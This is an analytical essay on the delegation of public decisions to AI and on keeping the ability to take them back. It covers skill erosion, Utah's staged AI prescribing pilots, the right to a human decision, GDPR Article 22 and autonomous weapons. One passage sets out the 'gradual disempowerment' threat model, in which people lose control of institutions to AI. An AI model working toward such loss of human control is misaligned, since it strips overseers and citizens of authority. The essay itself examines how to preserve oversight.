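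Neither study is strong evidence about offices, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, while a benefits official mostly needs to know the rules and judge documents. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a closer case, an accounting firm that stopped using software for its fixed-asset accounts. Neither staff nor managers had noticed that skills were fading. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the task without the software, and this caused major problems for clients. An earlier paper by the same team, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, also describes a loss of skill that was noticed only when a firm gave up its software.

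We can't tell from one firm how common this is. In a public agency, staff turnover may matter more than forgetting. If a fifth of caseworkers leave each year and the agency doesn't teach their replacements to decide cases, only about a third of those who know how will remain after five years.

### Four days in August 2020

Governments can reverse a delegation quickly when a replacement is ready. In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams in England because of COVID-19. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank pupils in each subject. It then set most final grades with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school with no recent top grades could therefore struggle to get one.

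Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had set about 39% of grades below the teachers' estimates. After protests, the government announced on 17 August that pupils would get the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

The reversal was fast partly because hundreds of thousands of families learned of the problem on the same morning. University places were also filling up, so a long inquiry would have come too late to help the pupils. Scotland had abandoned a similar system days earlier. But the main reason was that Ofqual already had a teacher's grade for every pupil. Without those grades, the government could have withdrawn the algorithm's results but would have had nothing to put in their place.

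The replacement also caused problems. The share of A-levels graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and universities had to find places for applicants they had just rejected.

### Failure by success

An AI system that works well may be harder to withdraw than one that fails immediately, because its success encourages the agency to cut staff. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this kind of outcome "failure by success". They use principal-agent theory to identify three problems that early gains in efficiency can hide:

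- **Assessability:** officials and citizens may be unable to understand how the system decides.
- **Dependency:** the government may lose the expertise it would need to take the work back.
- **Contestability:** people may have no clear way to challenge a decision.

Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment with about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom to see how the public would react to these problems. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, some had AI doing it with clear benefits, and the rest added a paragraph about one of the three problems to the AI version. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, on seven-point scales.

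Reading about AI's benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, an increase of 0.36 standard deviations. But it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, or 0.25 standard deviations. The warnings had much larger effects.

| Description | Average sense of lost control | Difference from human officials, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | – |
| AI with a warning about dependency | 5.43 | 0.89 |
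| AI with a warning about contestability | 5.36 | 0.84 |
| AI with a warning about assessability | 5.43 | 0.88 |

All three warnings also lowered trust below its level for human officials, even though people had read about the benefits too. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI, depending on the warning. In a pre-test with 301 people, the dependency warning added 1.57 points to people's agreement that the government could no longer function without AI, so they had understood it as intended.

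The experiment is good evidence that people dislike these features, but it did not test whether they mind them more in AI than in officials. No participant read a warning that caseworkers can also be hard to understand, replace or challenge. The experiment also measured reactions to a few paragraphs, so it cannot show whether trust would rise and then fall over years of use. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they could only approximate future opinion by telling people about the problems now.

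### Could many small delegations become permanent?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from single agencies to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. Governments and companies currently serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of that work, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, and competition would put any institution that held back at a disadvantage. Each delegation might look reversible, but an agency that wanted its work back would depend on suppliers, courts and other agencies that had also automated. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to an existential catastrophe, though they believe that research, regulation and international coordination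 could prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several such accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI will keep improving while people lose influence, and it criticises their scenarios for what they leave out. The assumption is questionable because progress in AI depends on investors, power stations and stable governments. A society that was losing control of its institutions might not be able to keep all of these going.

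Another objection is that people would notice and resist, as English pupils did. They might also use AI to defend their interests, for example by challenging decisions they could not afford to contest before. This objection is reasonable for sudden, visible harms, but weaker for a slow loss of staff and skills that managers may not notice. The argument remains a forecast, and nobody has measured how far the process has gone. Still, it gives governments a reason to count their delegations together, because agencies that plan to borrow staff from one another in an emergency could all be short of staff at once.

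### Delegating in stages

A government can preserve its ability to take back a decision right by granting it in stages. Utah is trying this with medical prescribing, which American law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic, under a programme that lets the state temporarily waive certain rules. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs $4 and the service covers about 190 medicines. Doctors must approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions are issued, and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules require it to involve a clinician.

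The state has already tightened these conditions. Doctronic could originally move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under that rule, the system could have qualified by renewing blood-pressure pills 250 times, then renewed asthma drugs without prior approval even if no doctor had ever checked its asthma renewals. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

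A second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in October in which AI writes new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the pilot reaches 500 patients, a doctor reviews every case afterwards, and later reviews a 10% sample each month. The pilot can move to the next stage only if the system agrees with doctors 95% of the time and causes no serious harm, and the state consents in writing. After a severe adverse event, doctors return to reviewing every case.

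These thresholds can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 250 cases. Even after all 1,250 checked cases in a group of medicines, the chance would be 29%. Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review under such designs becomes episodic rather than continuous. That is true, although the state could keep checking random samples for as long as the system operates.

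The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the prescription-renewal pilot at any time and for any reason. Ending it would also be practical for now, because doctors still renew most prescriptions. Doctronic received only 2,317 requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Ending the pilot would be much harder if clinics had stopped setting aside time for renewals.

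Who may order the withdrawal also matters. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend Doctronic immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it began, and argued that each renewal requires a clinician to check doses, side effects and drug interactions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, state officials replied that they consult practising specialists before approving such projects, and the pilot continued. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. The AI policy office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it may be slow to end a project it approved. It would be safer to let the medical board pause a pilot for a few weeks while someone independent reviewed it.

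### End dates and spare capacity

Utah's pilots also have a sunset clause, which ends a delegation on a set date unless someone renews it, so the government has to act to keep the system rather than to end it. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, for a year each time. Under the state's timetable, the Doctronic pilot was due to end in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in November, so the state had presumably extended it. An extension is reasonable if the results are good, but a renewal that nobody examines is little better than having no end date. The law could require the agency to publish error rates and a plan for working without the system before each renewal.

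A sunset clause is useful only if people can do the work when the system's authority expires. Random audits in which officials decide files from scratch can also help them keep the necessary skills. If an agency handles 12,000 claims a week, auditing 5% means deciding 600 files. At two files an hour, that would occupy ten people for 30 hours a week each. Those ten could train new staff, but they could not immediately replace the system, because deciding every claim at that pace would take 200 people. The agency would therefore also need an emergency rule, such as continuing existing payments while it recruits. It could test the whole plan by switching the system off for one announced day a year and counting how many claims its staff can decide.

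## Which decisions should neither an AI system nor an official hold?

When an agency revokes an AI system's authority to make a decision, it usually gives that authority to officials. For some decisions neither is a good choice, and a society can use a statute, a jury, a fixed rule, a lottery or a ban instead.

### Alternatives to delegation

Reserving decisions for a legislature can make them slow or hard to obtain. Until 1857, no English court could grant a divorce that allowed remarriage, so anyone who wanted one needed an Act of Parliament. Parliament passed just over 300 such Acts between 1700 and 1857, nearly all for husbands, and few people could afford the process. Legislatures now mostly avoid individual cases, but their general decisions can be delayed too. The US Congress, which sets the federal minimum wage by statute, left it at $7.25 for more than 15 years after July 2009, while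 prices rose by nearly half. The delay may be worth accepting when a decision requires compensating the losers, one of the tasks that Alesina and Tabellini would leave to politicians.

Citizens can also decide some cases as jurors. In *Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, as Notice & Comment explains. The agency's own judges had been deciding such cases. Jurors are hard to capture because they serve briefly. But they usually give no reasons, so nobody can tell whether they understood the evidence, and a jury trial costs far more than an agency hearing.

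For general questions, a government can convene a citizens' assembly, a group chosen at random to study an issue. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. It recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban with a provision allowing parliament to legislate, and 66% of voters approved this in a May 2018 referendum. The process took about 18 months, which is reasonable for changing a constitution but far too long for deciding on a building permit.

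A fixed rule works faster than deciding each case separately. Congress used to vote on each increase in Social Security pensions. In 1972 it raised them by 20%, and the larger cheques arrived in October, weeks before an election. The same law made pensions follow prices automatically from 1975, so that politicians could no longer time the increases to win votes. But the formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired. Their pensions would have grown much faster than Congress intended, so it had to rewrite the formula in 1977. With a fixed rule, there is no official to bribe or lobby in each case, but a mistake in the rule affects everyone it covers.

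Oregon used a lottery in 2008, when it had money for about 10,000 new places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. About 90,000 people joined the waiting list, and the state drew roughly 35,000 of them at random. About 30% of those drawn got insurance, because many did not complete the application or did not qualify. Officials checked eligibility but did not choose among eligible applicants. The lottery also let researchers compare winners with losers. They found less depression and financial strain among people who gained insurance, but no clear improvement in blood pressure after about two years.

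The drawback of a lottery is that it doesn't account for need, so a woman with untreated cancer had the same chance as a healthy man. Whether this matters depends on how well anyone can judge need. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 places, and half would gain 10 units of benefit each while the other half would gain 2. A lottery would produce 300 units on average, and perfect selection would produce 500. An assessor who gives 60% of the places to people who would gain 10 units would produce 340, but if the assessment uses up resources worth 100 units, the lottery is better.

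The law can also forbid everyone from making a particular decision. A German law once allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power. As Huq recounts, it held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as objects and depriving them of their rights. It did not think that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would violate the attackers' dignity. Under the ruling, if hijackers flew a full plane towards a stadium, no minister could lawfully order the air force to shoot it down, even to save the people in the stadium.

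### Reasons to withhold a decision

*How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a June 2026 memo to American states from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends asking whether to use AI at all before asking how. It is also worth asking whether an official should hold a given decision at all, and four kinds of reason can justify answering no.

Sometimes people disagree about the goal itself. Economists can estimate the cost of extending the lives of very old patients, but they have no special expertise in how much a society should spend on this, and neither does a language model. This is a good reason to send the general question to a legislature or an assembly. Once that body has settled it, an official or an AI system can apply the answer to individual patients.

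One reason to withhold a decision from both officials and AI systems is that the harm from a mistake cannot be undone. Since 1973, American authorities have exonerated about 200 people whom courts had sentenced to death. A more accurate judge or program would make fewer of these mistakes, but some people would still be wrongly convicted, and a prison sentence makes it possible to release them. The argument is much weaker where doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. If a child may be in danger at home, forbidding everyone to remove her would not avoid that risk.

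Sometimes nobody can check whether a delegate decided correctly. Suppose a government locked up 100 people who had committed no crime, because someone predicted that each had an 80% chance of killing. As with defendants jailed before trial, nobody would see what these people would have done if free, so the government could test the predictions only by releasing some of the people it considered most dangerous. The problem would be the same whether the predictions came from a psychiatrist or a machine-learning model, so it makes more sense to forbid this kind of detention than to compare the two.

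Some acts lose their point unless a particular person does them. If a program could predict a citizen's vote with 99% accuracy, letting it vote for her would hardly change the result of an election, but she would no longer be taking part in it. The same would be true if an official voted for her, however well he knew her views.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the state's duty to act on reasons, and the effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies such a right.

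Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq cautions against concluding from her case that everyone should have a right to reach such an official, because people with claims that deserved to fail would also use it, and the official would wrongly accept some of those claims.

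To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 30 ask for a human decision, and so do 190 of those rightly refused. If the official is right 80% of the time, she corrects 24 wrongful refusals but grants 38 claims that should have failed, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 64. Still, the right to a human decision would do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal were more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful grant, as it probably is for a family facing homelessness. As Huq argues, a human decision can increase errors, but whether it should be available also depends on which errors matter most.

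Huq argues that involving a person does not automatically make a decision more accurate, and he cites federal sentencing as evidence. In 2005, the Supreme Court freed judges from guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, and in one study they doubled. Human reviewers often perform poorly in other settings too, so Huq is right on this point.

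Defenders of the right to a human decision can answer that it doesn't depend on accuracy. Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq doubts that human decision-makers respect people more than machines do. A claimant may find it humiliating to have her failings examined by a hurried official who may dislike her. A machine could feel less judgemental. This is plausible for a benefit claim but less convincing for a prison sentence. The dignity argument may also exclude more than its defenders want, since in the German hijacking case it ruled out a decision by a human minister.

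The argument from democratic authority holds up better. On this view, citizens should be able to trace a contested choice to people they elected and can remove. This argument does not depend on the decision-maker's ability. A brilliant foreign judge might write a better abortion law than Irish voters did, but she would have no authority to impose it on them. Huq agrees that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, but he bases this on their technical limits, which have eased since 2020 because language models can now discuss ethics fluently.

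This argument rules out handing over the choice of aims to software or to an unelected official. But it does not give each claimant a right to a human decision. If a legislature sets the conditions for a benefit and authorises software to apply them, elected people have already made the important choices.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one made by a system that meets proper standards and relies on sound data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, in which Coglianese discusses Huq's article, describes a more even-handed right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would give people a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on the protections they have against other official decisions.

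*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) also concludes that the right to a human decision "has failed on all counts". It proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop" instead of relying on someone inside it. That could mean having people set a system's aims, hear challenges to its results, and decide whether to keep using it. This is better than asking an official to approve every file, as long as claimants can still reach someone with the power to correct a mistake.

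### What Congress may not hand over

Limits on delegation are much older than AI. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and in 1928 the Supreme Court held that Congress may delegate some of that power only if it gives the recipient an "intelligible principle" to follow. The law in that case let the president adjust import duties to match differences in production costs at home and abroad.

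The test is easy to pass. The Court has accepted an instruction to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", and it has struck down delegations for lack of a principle only in 1935. A newer rule, the major questions doctrine, is stricter and requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. In 2022, the Court used this doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The doctrine keeps large choices with elected legislators, but judges decide what counts as major, and if Congress cannot agree on a new law, the problem may go unsolved.

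In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo suggests applying these limits to AI systems that help govern other AI systems. A delegation to such a system would have a specific purpose and a clear guiding principle. Some matters might be off limits, such as the thresholds at which an AI company must treat a risk as critical, and the military use of autonomous AI. He suggests that people should design the rules on these matters, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that does. An AI system could still research a threshold and propose a figure, but an accountable person might have to accept or reject it. Caputo describes the analysis as preliminary.

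The intelligible-principle test could work better for AI than it has for agencies, because a legislature could try out the wording of a principle. It could give the same instruction to several models and have each decide 1,000 invented cases. If the models disagreed in 300, the principle would leave a lot undecided, and the legislature could make it more specific. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the principle is specific enough, since models often share mistakes.

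The major questions doctrine is harder to apply to AI systems. It works because an agency must defend its power in court when someone sues, but a model might settle a major question during ordinary work without anybody noticing. The doctrine also concerns which powers an agency has, not whether its staff or its software exercises them. An agency with clear authority over home care could therefore let a program make the decisions even if Congress had never considered this. A legislature that cares whether staff or software makes such decisions should specify which in the statute.

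### How the law limits automated decisions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a benefit. It allows them if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them. The last exception matters most for governments, because they can pass the authorising law themselves.

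European regulators say that human involvement must be more than a "token review". A plan in Nevada shows how hard this is to judge. According to AUSPUBLAW, an AI tool would draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes, and a human referee would review and sign each draft. Nevada is not subject to European law, but a referee with five minutes could hardly do more than read the draft, which might not be enough under Article 22.

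Two rulings by the EU's highest court have strengthened the article. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that a benefits office nearly always follows. In 2025, the court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put the claim to a court or regulator rather than refuse to answer.

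The largest penalty was against a company, Uber, which the Dutch regulator fined €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator found that software had also permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies this and plans to appeal.

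The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi, a digital-rights group, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise draft dropped those changes. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed their full negotiating position in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own. Article 22 therefore still applies as written.

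Britain loosened its version on 5 February 2026. Organisations there can now make significant decisions automatically for any lawful reason, as long as they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Outside those cases, a human may become involved only after the decision is made, so the protection depends on the people affected noticing a mistake and objecting.

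Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system to make or support a decision about someone, it fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
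| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person, and a cabinet committee must approve the system |

This approach is more sensible than one rule for every significant decision because it requires more protection as mistakes become harder to undo. But the department scores its own system, and a level IV decision goes to a person even if nobody has tested whether people make such decisions well.

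The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated matters, or to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The Act also requires that people be able to understand, override and stop high-risk systems, including many that decide on public benefits. For facial recognition, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission's November 2025 package would delay them until as late as December 2027.

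These bans cover only AI. An official who scored his neighbours' behaviour in a paper file would not break the AI Act, though he might break other laws. If the objection is that a government should not punish people for unrelated behaviour, the law should forbid this whether an official or an AI system does the scoring. A ban on AI alone makes sense when the danger comes from speed and scale, because a program can watch everyone rather than the few dozen people an official can watch.

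### Autonomous weapons

All four reasons for withholding a decision apply to killing in war. It is irreversible, its aims are contested, outsiders can rarely check what happened, and many people believe that only a person should decide to kill. Yet few states would give up armed force, so governments have mostly argued about whether a machine should be allowed to choose targets.

At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, countries agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

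The case for allowing some autonomy is strongest for defensive weapons. A ship under attack may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot, and the target is not a person. Supporters of autonomy also point out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. That comparison is hard to make because armies rarely publish reliable records of whom they killed by mistake.

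On the other side, one software flaw could make thousands of drones misidentify the same kind of vehicle, and drones cannot refuse to fire on a crowd unless someone has built them to. Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, accepts that there may be an obligation to keep a person involved in drone strikes. If people must take part in each strike, there will probably be fewer strikes. He adds the condition that human involvement should not seriously harm the war effort, and armies will dispute whether that condition is met.

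Both the United States and China say they favour human control, but the phrase can mean very little. A Pentagon directive from 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each target. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that met several conditions, one of which was that nobody could stop them after launch, so the ban might not cover a weapon with an off switch. After the two countries' presidents met in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to China's account, AI should always remain under human control. Involvement is a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds would be involved but have little control. Neither government published a written agreement that defines these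 terms.

States have sometimes banned a weapon outright. An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, because it explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, without anyone deciding at that moment to kill. A 1997 treaty bans these mines completely, so its members cannot avoid the ban by having a soldier set them off. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries that border Russia have recently left because they want mines to defend themselves.

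Requiring humans to control a decision leaves open which humans should hold it, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. This is a sensible precaution against a computer error, but in the United States it leaves the decision with one person, since the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Some members of Congress have proposed barring the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. Opponents reply that this would make American threats less credible and an attack on an ally more likely. This debate is about whether any one person should hold the power, and it would be the same without AI.
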